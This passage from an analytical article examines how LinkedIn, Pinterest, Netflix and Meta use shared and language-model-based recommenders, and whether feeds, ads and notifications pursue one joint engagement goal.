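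Ramanujam and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters on 5 million pairs of members and posts. The same model creates embeddings for members, from their profiles and the posts they engaged with, and for posts, from their text, author and popularity. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings are closest to the member's. The untuned model's top ten included 24 per cent of the final ranker's top ten posts, and the fine-tuned model's included 42 per cent.

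When the prompts gave raw popularity counts, which can run to tens of thousands, the similarity between member and post had almost no correlation with the post's popularity (−0.004). The engineers then added popularity as a percentage and cut each post to its first 60 tokens. The correlation rose to 0.116, and on a smaller dataset the share of the ranker's top posts that the model found rose from 15.8 to 18.4 per cent. The engineers made both changes together, so the test does not show how much the percentages helped.

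LinkedIn keeps the system fast by computing embeddings in advance. A cluster of 48 GPUs updates the embeddings of members and posts within about half an hour of new activity, and another 24 GPUs hold the index and search it in under 50 milliseconds. In an A/B test that used the same ranker in both groups, revenue rose by 0.8 per cent and the number of people who engaged with the feed each day rose by 0.2 per cent. Among members with few connections, the increases were 3.29 and 1.17 per cent. Several of these results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ramanujam and colleagues (2026) later published the work in a conference track for deployed applications.

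This model serves only one surface, so its prompts don't need to name the surface. It also leaves out posts from a member's own connections, which make up most of what people see in the LinkedIn feed.

### Feed SR and the ranker LinkedIn rejected

For ranking, LinkedIn built a dedicated model, Feed SR. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had served most of the feed's traffic for over three months. Feed SR is a transformer that reads the last 1,000 posts the member was shown, with one token for each post and one for what the member did. It scores about 500 candidates, placed at the end of the sequence, in one pass. A final layer predicts each action, and LinkedIn uses a value formula to combine the predictions.

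In A/B tests against the old ranker, Feed SR raised time spent by 2.10 per cent and the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent. The gains were largest among daily users, at 2.38 and 4.07 per cent, and smallest among monthly users, at 0.82 and 1.86 per cent. New members showed no significant change. This is roughly the opposite of the retrieval model's pattern, which makes sense because Feed SR models long histories and has more data to use for frequent users.

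Before Feed SR, the team had tried a ranker that used prompts much like those above. They wrote a post's features as text, asked a fine-tuned language model whether the member would click, and used its score for "Yes" as the prediction. Early offline results were promising, but the ranker never beat the production model in live use. Hertel and colleagues give three reasons for preferring Feed SR.

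- The language model could not always make good use of numbers written as text, such as a post's 382 likes. Feed SR takes popularity and the strength of the tie between reader and author as ordinary numerical inputs, many of which enter after the transformer. Popularity alone improved its AUC for long views by 2.5 per cent.
- Each post took hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens a post, a prompt of 30,000 tokens holds only 100 posts, whereas Feed SR needs 2,000 tokens for 1,000 posts.
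- The language model did well on posts from outside the member's network but struggled with posts from connections, because text conveys the strength of a relationship poorly.

LinkedIn still uses a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to turn each member's profile into an embedding every day, which Feed SR takes as an input. Adding this input improved the AUC for long views by more than 2 per cent among members with fewer than ten recorded actions. The language model is good at extracting information about people from their profiles, while a specialised network handles their behaviour.

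### Does 360Brew run the LinkedIn feed?

LinkedIn's publications do not show that 360Brew runs the company's feed, despite the model's scale and claimed gains over production models. Sanjabi and Firooz describe a pre-production model and report only offline tests. Hertel and colleagues say that Feed SR ranks most of the feed, and they do not mention 360Brew. They rejected a language-model ranker that may or may not have been related to 360Brew. Their example of a starting point for that ranker is Llama 3, while 360Brew began as Mixtral.

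The retrieval model is not 360Brew either, although the projects share some authors. Ramanujam and colleagues fine-tuned their own 3-billion-parameter Llama and cite the 360Brew work for its experiments on which past posts to include in a prompt. Search also has a separate model. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a language-model retriever for job and people search, trained on search traffic labelled by an 8-billion-parameter model. 360Brew may have influenced all of these projects, but they look more like a family of specialised models than one model given a different prompt for each page.

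### PinRec and the choice between saves and clicks

Pinterest's PinRec uses learned embeddings where 360Brew uses sentences, and it is told the desired result as well as the surface. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PinRec*, describe a retrieval model that learns from up to a year of a person's searches and positive engagements across the home feed, search and Related Pins, the list that PinFM's engineers call Related Items. A transformer reads this sequence, and an output network shared by all surfaces produces the embedding of an item to look for:

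item to look for = O(h, outcome, surface, time ahead)

Here h is the transformer's summary of the history, and the other three inputs are embeddings that Pinterest can choose. During training, the engineers set the outcome to what the person did with the next item. If the person saved it, the network learns what people save after such a history. When serving requests, Pinterest can set the outcome to a save or a click and get a different embedding for each from the same history.

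PinRec's budget sets how many candidates it retrieves for each outcome. In the home feed tests, the engineers reserved 10 per cent for clicks that lead off the site, 5 per cent for long clicks and 5 per cent for other actions. They divided the remaining 80 per cent between saves and ordinary clicks in five different ways. If the system needs 1,000 candidates, with 60 per cent for saves and 20 per cent for clicks, it retrieves 600 items near the "save" embedding and 200 near the "click" embedding. As the engineers moved budget from clicks to saves, people saved more of the items PinRec supplied and clicked on fewer. The budget therefore builds the company's priorities into which items reach the ranker, before any value formula applies.

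In offline tests, telling the model which action the person actually took next increased the share of future items it found by 1.9 per cent for saves and 6.2 per cent for off-site clicks, and telling it the wrong action reduced that share. A live system cannot know the next action, so the live results are more informative.

| Surface | Version tested | Change against a group without PinRec |
|---|---|---|
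| Home feed | Conditioned on outcome, several items per step | Time spent +0.55%, clicks on the home feed +3.33% |
| Search | Not conditioned | Saves in search +4.21%, clicks in search +3.00% |
| Related Pins | Conditioned on outcome | Time spent +0.30%, saves across the site +0.63% |

The home feed tests also separate the effect of conditioning. Without it, PinRec raised clicks by 1.87 per cent and left time spent almost unchanged. With conditioning on the outcome, clicks rose by 4.01 per cent and time spent by 0.16 per cent. For each version, however, Agarwal and colleagues report the group with the best result on the number of sessions in which the person took some action. Picking the best of five groups tends to favour one that benefited from chance, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

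The comparisons vary the outcome but never isolate the surface signal, so they do not show how much PinRec gains from it. Pinterest also did not test PinRec against the same network trained for one surface. The tests do show that a shared retrieval model can add useful candidates on three surfaces. The embeddings also improved search ads, lowering the cost of a conversion by 1.83 per cent and raising shopping conversions in the United States by 1.87 per cent.

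PinRec's successor, *UniPinRec*, reverses the role of the action, which it learns to predict. Each event in its input combines an item with what the person did, and training hides some of the actions at random for the network to fill in. The model that finds candidates can therefore also predict whether a person will save or hide each one. In live tests it raised saves by 0.95 per cent on a surface that suggests more items for a person's board, and push notification opens by 0.91 per cent. It handled 63.6 per cent more requests per second than two separate models, because the ranking step reuses the history that retrieval has already processed.

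### Netflix's GenRec

Netflix has taken a language model further into live ranking than LinkedIn has. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that takes as text input a member's viewing history, facts about titles, and context such as the surface, device and time of day. The ranker starts from an open-source language model and is trained in two phases. It is separate from the foundation model that Netflix pretrains from scratch every month.

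1. Phase 1 teaches the model about Netflix's catalogue and its members while preserving its general ability with language. Netflix repeats this phase infrequently.
2. Phase 2 trains the result to rank titles, with recent data and with rewards that reflect the company's aims. Netflix repeats it more often, to keep up with new titles and changing tastes.

GenRec processes the prompt once and condenses it into a single embedding, which a scoring layer compares with a learned embedding for every title in Netflix's catalogue. It can therefore rank the entire catalogue in one pass without writing out the names of titles, and it cannot recommend a title outside the catalogue.

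The rewards act as weights on the training examples. Separate models estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is associated with later outcomes, such as members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. If they gave a weight of 2 to a film in a genre new to the member and 0.5 to the sixth episode of a series in one evening, an error on the film would count four times as much as an error on the episode. Netflix also uses weights to balance films, series, games and live events.

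Long prompts are expensive to serve, so the engineers dropped very short plays, summarized binge-watching and shortened the wording. This cut the prompt from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700 and the serving cost to about a third, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

In offline tests, GenRec's mean reciprocal rank was about 1.6 per cent higher than that of Netflix's established ranker, with about a fortieth as many labelled examples in Phase 2. That count excludes the Phase 1 data and the original language model's training data. In a four-week A/B test on about 10 per cent of Netflix's traffic, the company's core metric, which Li and colleagues do not name, rose by 0.006 per cent. They describe the change as statistically significant and meaningful at Netflix's scale. Large gains over a specialist refined over many years are hard to achieve, and matching it is a notable result for a first version.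 Li and colleagues do not compare GenRec's running costs with the old ranker's, so the published evidence is not enough to judge whether it is worth its price.

### What a general model gives up

Netflix's experiments on the two phases give the most direct measure of the gap between a general model and a specialist. Phase 2, which specialises the general Phase 1 model for ranking, raised the offline ranking metric by 35 to 50 per cent over a fresh Phase 1 model. Two weeks later, the gain had grown to about 80 per cent. Part of the gain comes from newer data, and part from training on the ranking task itself. Starting from the Phase 1 model rather than an off-the-shelf language model improved results by 10 to 20 per cent.

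This fits badly with the idea of one model that handles any surface after a change of prompt. 360Brew's results on unfamiliar surfaces support that idea, but it was matching older specialist systems, and nobody has published a comparison with a copy of 360Brew fine-tuned for those surfaces. LinkedIn's failed feed ranker is limited evidence against general models, because engineers had fine-tuned it for the feed. It was held back by the computation that text requires and by poor handling of numbers and relationships, which would also have affected a model that served only the feed. PinRec avoids much of this by using embeddings for items and actions, but it can serve a new surface only after training on it.

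Li and colleagues estimate that the cost of a request is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the length of the prompt. By that rule, a 150-billion-parameter model with a 16,000-token prompt costs about 140 times as much as a 10-billion-parameter model with a 1,700-token prompt. The true ratio for 360Brew would be lower, because a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. Sanjabi and Firooz argue that the extra computing saves labour, since a fairly small team built 360Brew in nine months, while each production model had needed a team at least as large for years. They do not put a price on the computing or the labour, and a company with a few heavily used surfaces may well find specialized models cheaper.

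The language models that have reached live users at LinkedIn and Netflix mostly run before the request arrives. LinkedIn prepares its embeddings in the background, and Netflix tested GenRec on surfaces where it computes recommendations in batches. Tubi's language model runs during the request, but it is small.

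## Whether posts, ads and notifications serve one joint goal

A model that takes the surface as an input can predict what a person will do with a post, an ad or a notification, but the company still has to choose what counts as a good outcome. It can use one network everywhere with a separate objective for each surface, or use separate networks that all optimize one combined objective.

### Two ways to write the objective

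With separate goals, each surface s shows the item a that has the highest value on that surface:

choose a to maximise Vₛ(a) = Σₖ wₛₖ pₛₖ(a)

This is the usual value formula, with separate weights wₛₖ for each surface. A shared backbone changes only the predictions pₛₖ. The formula leaves out what happens on other surfaces, or next week, unless engineers add a term for it.

A joint goal covers a whole series of choices:

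J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ rₛ(t) ]

The reward rₛ(t) is what the company gains on surface s at time t, such as minutes of use. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 per day, a minute of use 30 days from now counts for about 0.04 of a minute today. The company chooses both γ and the reward, which could instead be revenue or subscription length.

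No system can work out J from scratch for each request. It can estimate the part that depends on the choice at hand:

Q(x, a) = expected reward from now on, over all surfaces, if the system shows a to a person in situation x

The two objectives lead to the same choices if a choice on one surface does not change what people do on the others or what they do later, and if value is measured in the same unit on every surface. People have limited time, so a choice on one surface usually does change what they do on the others to some degree.

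### A notification that loses a minute

Suppose a platform can notify someone about a new video. The person would watch 4 minutes of video but spend 3 minutes less in the feed, because they were going to open the app that evening anyway. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the notification annoys them enough to turn notifications off, which would reduce their time on the platform by 200 minutes over the following months.

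A notification ranker that counts only the viewing that follows its own messages scores this one at +4, so the system sends it. A joint goal counts

4 − 3 − 0.01 × 200 = −1

and the system does not send it. If the platform sent a million notifications like this, the notification team could report 4 million extra minutes of viewing. Total time in the app would fall by 1 million minutes, and 10,000 people would have turned notifications off.

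In this case the joint optimizer is less intrusive and also better at holding the person's total attention. It withholds the message only because doing so leads to more time in the app. If the chance of the person turning notifications off were below 0.5 per cent, the total would be positive and the system would send the message. It would also send it to someone who would not otherwise have opened the app, because the message would displace nothing and the total would be 4 − 2 = +2.

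A joint goal can also justify a message that a narrow ranker would drop. For example, a notification to someone who has drifted away from the app might lead to only half a minute of viewing on average, but have a 2 per cent chance of restarting a habit worth 300 minutes. With the same 1 per cent risk as before, the joint total is 0.5 + 6 − 2 = 4.5 minutes. A ranker that requires at least one minute of viewing per message would not send it.

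The result depends heavily on how far ahead the company looks. If the 200 minutes are 10 minutes a week for 20 weeks, a goal that covers only the next two weeks counts 20 of them. The total becomes 4 − 3 − 0.2 = +0.8, so the joint optimizer sends the same unwelcome message as the notification ranker.

### How Meta, LinkedIn and Pinterest choose notifications

Companies were working on this problem well before they had recommendation foundation models. Facebook used to rank notifications by the predicted chance of a click or a meaningful interaction. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe its move to *reinforcement learning*, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards that may arrive only after a series of choices. For each candidate notification, the system can either send it or drop it. The reward counts the person's activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty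 for each notification sent. The system estimates the long-term value of both options and sends the notification if

Q(send) − Q(drop) > threshold

In the example above, Q(send) is 4 − 2 = 2 and Q(drop) is 3, the feed time the person would have spent anyway, so the difference is −1. Subtracting Q(drop) removes the activity that would have happened without the message, which click prediction cannot do. Gauci and colleagues report that the new policy improved both activity and meaningful interactions for the notification types where Facebook used it.

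LinkedIn has taken a similar approach. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) argue that people react to a sequence of notifications, so crediting a single one will often be wrong. Their model learns "offline", from a record of past decisions, rather than by testing new ones on users. The record has to include varied decisions, so the engineers first let the live system explore. Such a model tends to overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the record, because there is too little data to correct its estimates. A companion paper by Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a training method that lowers these estimates. LinkedIn fully deployed the resulting system.

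*Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest* (Zhao, Narita and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that sets how many notifications each user should get, instead of judging each one, to maximise long-term engagement. Pinterest introduced it in mid-2017. It sent significantly fewer notifications than the company's previous machine-learning approach, while the click rate on notifications and people's engagement with the site rose. This matches the pattern in the worked example, although the system handled only notifications.

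Instagram has a simpler way to limit repetition. Meta's engineering post *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that multiplies a notification's relevance score by penalties for being too similar to recent ones, such as those about the same author or part of the app. A notification with a score of 0.10 and penalty factors of 0.8 and 0.5 would end up with 0.04. Meta says people now get fewer notifications and engage with more of them. The penalties are a hand-designed substitute for an estimate of the future harm from annoying someone, which a system with a joint goal would try to estimate directly.

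All of these systems were built for notifications alone, and there is little published evidence that notifications have joined the large shared models. The clearest case is Pinterest's UniPinRec, which raised push notification opens in a live test. Opens measure only one surface, and the result does not show whether people spent more time on Pinterest or whether more of them turned notifications off. Notifications could therefore share a model with the home feed and still have their own goal. Facebook's 2018 system, by contrast, had its own model but used a reward that counted activity beyond the notification itself.

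### Experiments with one goal for several surfaces

Alibaba ran an early live test of a joint goal on two search pages. Its shopping site Taobao has a main search that covers the whole site and another inside individual shops, and people often move between the two. *Learning to Collaborate* (2018), by researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, describes how the company trained both rankers for the shopper's whole visit.

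Each page has its own *actor*, a network that sets the weights for ranking products on that page. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each step, passes both actors a message about what the shopper has seen and done so far on either page. During training, a single *critic* estimates the total future reward over both pages:

Q(what the page knows, message, weights chosen) ≈ future reward on both pages

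Training then adjusts each actor to raise the critic's estimate. The critic is needed only for training. When a shopper searches, the actor for that page chooses the weights alone.

For example, suppose main search can put one of two products first. On average, product X brings in $1.00 in direct sales, while product Y brings in $0.80 in direct sales and another $0.50 from shoppers it leads into a shop. A main-search ranker that maximises its own sales puts X first. The joint critic values Y at $1.30, so training moves main search towards Y, even though main search's own sales fall.

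In live tests, the joint method performed better overall than methods that optimised the two pages separately. The two actors shared no ranking network, so a company can pursue a joint goal without merging its rankers. However, the setting was easy because both were search pages and a sale is worth the same on either.

*Whole-Chain Recommendations* (2020), by Xiangyu Zhao and colleagues, extended the idea to recommendations on a shopping site's entrance and product pages. The two recommenders share a memory of the shopper's behaviour and train to maximise the reward for the session. *Jointly Learning to Recommend and Advertise* (2020), from some of the same researchers, combines posts with ads. One level chooses a list of items to keep the person satisfied over time. A second level decides whether to insert an ad, which ad, and where, weighing revenue against the harm to later use. Its experiments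 used recorded data, so they did not show how people would react to the live system.

Work from 2025 and 2026 more often builds a wider goal into the weights of a ranker for one part of the product. Netflix's GenRec gives more weight in training to viewing that tends to come before a member returns to the service. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System at Pinterest* (2025) describes a model that chooses the weights of the ads value formula for each request, which engineers used to do by hand. The model improved click rates in a live test. Both systems automate decisions about what to value, but Pinterest's controls only ads, and GenRec chooses only among titles in Netflix's catalogue. None of these experiments puts posts, ads, search and notifications under one objective.

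One obstacle is that effects on a total are hard to measure. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16 σ² / δ²

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the measure between people. Suppose a notification changes weekly time in the app by 1 minute, and weekly time varies between people with a standard deviation of 300 minutes. The test then needs 16 × 90,000, or about 1.4 million people in each group. To detect a rise in the open rate from 4 to 5 per cent, it needs only about 7,000. A large platform can run the bigger test, but it would learn only the average effect of that type of notification. A joint model has to estimate the effect for a particular person at a particular moment, with the same noise in the data. It is much easier to train on opens, clicks and likes, which arrive quickly and clearly belong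 to one item.

### Posts and ads at Meta

A joint goal for posts and ads also needs a rate for converting people's time into money. Suppose an extra ad earns the platform 1.2 cents but makes the average person leave 2 minutes earlier, and each lost minute would have earned 0.5 cents from later ads. The ad is worth 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 cents, so a joint system shows it. For someone who would leave 3 minutes earlier, the ad is worth 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 cents, so the system shows another post instead. An ads ranker that only compares ads with each other would pick the same ad for both people, because leaving the slot out is not one of its options.

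Meta manages this trade-off partly through *ad load*, the number of ads it shows among the posts. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), finance chief Susan Li divided the business into providing experiences that people engage with and earning more from that engagement. She split the second task into choosing the level of ads within organic content and improving how well the ads work for businesses. Meta says it tries to show ads when and where they are most relevant to people, so ad load probably varies from person to person. But it still describes ad load, ads ranking and the ranking of posts as separate lines of work.

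On the same call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta could be thought of as "three giant transformers", which run recommendations for Facebook, for Instagram and for ads. He said the company was working to combine them into a single AI system that would "effectively run our family of apps and business". He did not list notifications separately.

Zuckerberg did not say what the combined system would maximise. If it had one backbone with separate heads for posts and ads, Meta could keep today's objectives and still call it a single system. His phrase about running the apps and the business suggests something broader, but it loosely describes an unfinished project.

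Meta reported more gains from merging models within ads. Li said the company had removed about a hundred ads models since it introduced Lattice in 2023, and expected to merge another two hundred into a smaller number over the coming years. Extending Lattice to ads for apps raised conversions for those ads by nearly 3 per cent. Meta also combined retrieval and early-stage ranking into a single model in Andromeda, which it credited with a 14 per cent rise in ads quality on Facebook. These mergers simplify the ads system but do not combine it with the system that ranks ordinary posts.

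Nine months later, Li described a more specific plan in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), saying the company was building foundation models designed to recommend organic content and ads simultaneously. Meta had reached its first research milestone by continuously pretraining a large model on recommendation data and finding "healthy scaling laws", meaning that the model improved in a regular way as it grew. This is a good reason to train a larger model, but it is not a live test, and a model can predict behaviour on posts and ads equally well without weighing the value of one against the other.

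Some of the groundwork is already in use. Li said that in the second quarter of 2026 Meta improved its user models so that they analyse both ads and organic activity. These improvements, together with GEM and sequence learning, raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3 per cent and produced the rise in conversions that Meta reported for that quarter. Meta said the models also improved users' experience but gave no separate figure for that. The gain for ads is easy to explain without a joint goal. Someone who watches bicycle repair videos is more likely to buy a bicycle pump, and an ads ranker can use that fact even if it is optimised only for ads.

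Meta has also begun using language models to describe posts and ads without relying on who has already clicked on them. On Instagram, a language model now records the topic, tone and other qualities of every public Reel and feed post, which ranking models and content-policy systems can use. AdExchanger reports that language models also describe each ad with *semantic tokens*, a shared set of codes for attributes such as brand, colour, fit and style. Meta has presented these as separate projects, but if both descriptions used the same codes, one model could directly compare a video about running with an ad for running shoes.

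### What Meta had shipped by October 2026

According to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*, Li said on the next results call, on 21 October 2026, that the Generative Recommender had raised conversions by nearly 2 per cent for targeted audience segments in Facebook's feeds. The Generative Recommender is a system based on language models that predicts the best ad for a person. Meta had also extended GEM to combine recommendation data from different platforms. This raised conversions by 1.7 per cent for campaigns that lead off Meta's apps, and raised conversions inside apps by 9.6 per cent.

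Li also said that as Meta bases more of its systems on language models, it will learn more about people's preferences from organic content as well as recommendations. AdExchanger's article does not mention the single system for posts and ads, but it is short and written for an advertising audience, so Meta may well have discussed the project on the call.

A week later, Meta announced the retrieval model that runs beside Andromeda and draws on both posts and ads. According to AdExchanger, smaller models for each surface still do the ranking.

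| When Meta described it | What it described | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One system to replace the three for Facebook, Instagram and ads | Plan |
| July 2026 | Foundation models for posts and ads together | Research, with one pretraining milestone |
| July 2026 | User models that analyse activity on both posts and ads | In use, with gains reported for Facebook ads |
| October 2026 | Ads retrieval based on engagement with both posts and ads | In use beside the older retrieval model |

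The parts in use share information about people and help Meta choose among ads. Meta has not reported using any of them to decide whether to show a person an ad or a post, or whether to send a notification.

### Launch decisions as an outer loop

A company with entirely separate rankers can still pursue a joint goal through the way it decides what to launch. Engineers change one ranker and run an A/B test, and managers look at measures for the whole app as well as for that surface. If total use goes up, they keep the change. If θ stands for everything the company currently runs and θ′ for the same system with one change, the rule is

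new system = θ′ if J(θ′) > J(θ), otherwise θ

When people run many tests and keep only the changes that raise the total, they are optimizing the total, even if the rankers themselves optimize only clicks or likes.

If the test ran long enough, the process would catch the notification that reduces total time in the app by a minute. The notification team's own measure would show a gain of 4 minutes per message, but managers who required a gain in total time would reject the change, even though nobody had given the ranker a joint goal.

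Many of the live results that companies publish include measures of this kind. Pinterest reported PinFM's effect on saves across all of Pinterest, and Netflix judged GenRec by the company's core metric. When Meta described its largest single improvement to Reels ranking so far, the first result Li gave was a 0.15 per cent increase in Instagram sessions, or visits to the app. For a person who opens Instagram ten times a day, that is one extra visit about every 67 days. Time that merely moved from the feed to Reels would not raise this figure. Li did not say that it decided the launch, but Meta is now bringing the same design to the feed.

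The A/B testing loop is much coarser than a joint model would be, because a test usually measures the effect on the average user. Suppose a type of notification adds 2 minutes of total use for half of the people who get it and removes 4 minutes for the other half. Average use falls by 1 minute, so the company drops the notification. A joint model that could tell the two groups apart would send it only to the first half, and average use across everyone would rise by 1 minute. A company can test groups separately, but only the groups somebody has thought of.

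Testing one change at a time can also miss changes that work only together. Suppose the feed team adds more long videos, and total time falls by 1 minute because few people start them. The notification team separately promotes long videos, and total time falls by 1 minute because people open the app and find few of them in the feed. Both changes together might add 3 minutes, but the company would miss this gain because it would reject each change on its own. A system that trained both the feed and notifications to increase total time could find the combination if it explored widely enough to try it.

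A launch rule also depends on what the test measures and for how long. The two-week calculation for the unwelcome notification gave +0.8 minutes, so a two-week test could approve a change that loses time over 20 weeks. Companies can detect such losses by keeping a small group of users on the old system for many months. A test on one app can also miss losses on another. The Reels result is for Instagram, and some of the extra visits may have come from people who would otherwise have opened Facebook.

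The outer loop makes it hard to tell from a company's architecture what goals its recommenders serve. Separate rankers that have passed years of app-wide tests may fit together quite well, while a new shared model may still optimize clicks on each page. A joint model would mainly change how fast and how finely the company can make trade-offs. Managers compare versions of a ranker over days or weeks. Zuckerberg described the planned system as improving the trillions of recommendations Meta makes every day, and a model with a joint goal could weigh each one's effect on the rest of the app.

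## Is a shared model a more general optimizer of attention?

A ranker optimizes attention narrowly, by picking the highest-scoring items available on one surface for one person at one moment. A shared model could be more general in some ways and not others. Public evidence suggests that shared models affect more of a person's choices than the rankers they replace, and that some of what they learn on one surface is useful on another. There is little sign that they optimize for outcomes further in the future, and no published experiment shows whether they gain more than those rankers by changing what people want.

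### Four properties to test

| Property | Meaning | What would show that a shared model has more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many of a person's choices the model affects | Replacing one model changes what people see on several surfaces at once |
| Transfer | Whether what it learns on one surface works on another | Adding one surface's data improves results on another |
| Horizon | Whether it gives up engagement now for more later | It more often shows items that get fewer clicks today but raise total use weeks later |
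| Influence | Whether it gains by changing what people want | People's tastes move further towards what is easy to predict or satisfy, and engagement rises because of it |

These signs count only if the shared model and the separate rankers have the same total size, features and value formulas, because changing any of these can raise engagement by itself. Most published comparisons changed several of them at once.

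Breadth and transfer depend mostly on what a company shares, while horizon and influence depend mostly on what it trains the system to maximise. A list of the most popular videos that fills the home page, the search page and every notification has great breadth but no horizon. Facebook's 2018 notification system had a longer horizon but less breadth, since it weighed later activity but controlled only notifications. A company could therefore merge all its rankers without lengthening the horizon of any of them.

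### What a shared model can see and spread

One argument that a shared model is a more general optimizer is that it pools data from several surfaces. Someone who searches for paint colours, lingers on videos about small kitchens and clicks on an ad for shelves is probably furnishing a home, but no single surface's records would show it. People do carry a purpose from one surface to another. *Learning to Collaborate* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in logs from millions of Taobao shoppers, the switching rate was 25.46 per cent from main search to in-shop search and 9.12 per cent in the other direction.

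Sharing a model also spreads mistakes. Every ranker relies on a proxy, such as clicks, for what the company or its users want, and a proxy can fail, for example by rewarding posts that make people angry. Suppose a platform has four surfaces, and any newly trained ranker has a 10 per cent chance of overrating such posts. With four independent rankers, the chance that at least one surface has the flaw is 34 per cent, and the chance that all four have it is 1 in 10,000. With one shared model, both chances are 10 per cent. The average number of flawed surfaces is 0.4 either way. A flaw is less likely to appear with the shared model, but it would affect every surface, leaving engineers no unaffected surface for comparison. However, separate rankers that all use clicks as their proxy probably share the flaw already.

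Independent rankers also make different predictions about the same person, which can be useful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models whose predictions for the same person conflict. Suppose a video would be ideal for someone, and two separate rankers each have a 60 per cent chance of identifying it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows the video is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent. A shared model with a 70 per cent chance of identifying it is more accurate on each surface, but if it makes the same prediction on both, the person has only a 70 per cent chance of ever seeing the video.

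In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan derive conditions under which two firms that hire with the same algorithm can lower the average quality of hiring across both firms, even when the algorithm is more accurate case by case.

It is less clear how much this matters for models that share only some parts. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tests whether shared components cause the same people to lose out everywhere. Sharing training data reliably had that effect, while sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how engineers adapted the model to each task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites this work as evidence that a common foundation model makes exclusion worse, but the original results don't justify so strong a claim. For recommenders, the results suggest that pooled event sequences may align the mistakes of different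 surfaces more than a common backbone does, but this is a guess because the tests used fairness benchmarks and vision and language tasks, not feeds or search pages.

### Why merging may change little

Most deployed systems still predict only the next action or the next few. Merging them doesn't change the weights people set in each value formula. More accurate predictions make the same weights more effective at holding attention, but a company can improve its predictions without merging surfaces.

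*OneRec* (2025) describes a model that replaces the retrieval and ranking stages on the main page of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Engineers compared it with the existing multi-stage system in an A/B test on 1 per cent of the page's traffic. A version with 0.1 billion parameters raised total watch time by 0.57 per cent, and a version with 1 billion raised it by 1.21 per cent. Further training to align the larger version with people's preferences lifted the gain to 1.68 per cent. The average time people spent on each video rose by 6.56 per cent. These gains came from a better design, a larger network and a better training objective on one surface.

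Companies also judge separate rankers by app-wide measures. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new ranker for Kuaishou's largest short-video channel, on 5 per cent of traffic. Watch time rose 0.73 per cent on the main app and 1.11 per cent on a lighter version, while time in the app rose 0.10 and 0.26 per cent. Time in the app may have risen less because some of the extra watching replaced other activity there. A company that uses the app-wide figure to decide which rankers to launch is already tuning a single-surface ranker for total attention.

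This tuning does not remove every conflict between surfaces. At Taobao, Feng and colleagues observed that raising the click rate in product search lowered it in search ads, and that raising sales through main search could lower sales through search inside shops. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2019) argue in *Whole-Chain Recommendations* that using one strategy everywhere can also be suboptimal, because each page has its own characteristics. These conflicts support a joint goal more than a shared network, since both teams kept a separate recommender for each page.

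### Breadth and transfer

Shared models have more breadth than separate rankers. Unlike a change to a single ranker, a change to Meta's GEM or to the large user model that Xiong and colleagues describe can alter which ads people see in several places on the same day.

But a shared model may affect many choices without determining any of them. In its live tests at Pinterest, *UniPinRec* collected two to three times as many candidates as it needed, ranked them and passed on the best. A separate production ranker still made the later decisions, and the engineers note that this diluted the new model's effect. To measure breadth properly, a company would replace the shared component and calculate the share of items that change on each surface. None of the companies that built these systems has published that figure. The broadest systems in use also do not choose between a post, an ad and a notification.

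The evidence suggests that what a shared model learns on one surface can help on another, though not always. Viewing history improved Tubi's search results, and LinkedIn's 360Brew matched dedicated models in offline tests on surfaces missing from its training data. But negative transfer at Meta and the failure of Pinterest's PinFM when frozen show that the benefit often depends on adapting the model to each surface. The successful cases mostly involve related surfaces, so it is still unclear whether a model trained on how people scroll can also predict when to interrupt them with a notification.

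### How far ahead the models look

Training a model only to predict the next event gives no weight to later events. Netflix has gone a little further, using a loss that counts several future titles and training weights that favour viewing linked to members returning. A team training a ranker for one surface could make both choices too.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train for later rewards, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews the results of using it in YouTube's recommender. Engineers had to train on records of what an earlier system had shown, which overrepresent whatever that system favoured. In a simulation where the earlier system showed the least rewarding items too often, uncorrected training inherited the bias and missed the best item, while training with a correction found it. In live tests, changes of this kind moved watch time by less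 than 1 per cent. Each test compared a new version of one component with the previous version, so the tests do not isolate the effect of a longer horizon.

Pooled data could make it easier for a model to learn to optimize for longer-term engagement. Suppose someone sees a cookery video in their feed on Monday, doesn't press "like", and searches for its maker on Thursday. The feed's log shows only a video that got no like, while the pooled event sequence also includes the search. A model trained on that sequence could learn that such videos lead to later engagement, but only if its objective rewards the later search. Nobody has published a test in which merging surfaces led a model to accept less engagement now for more later.

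### Gains from changing the audience

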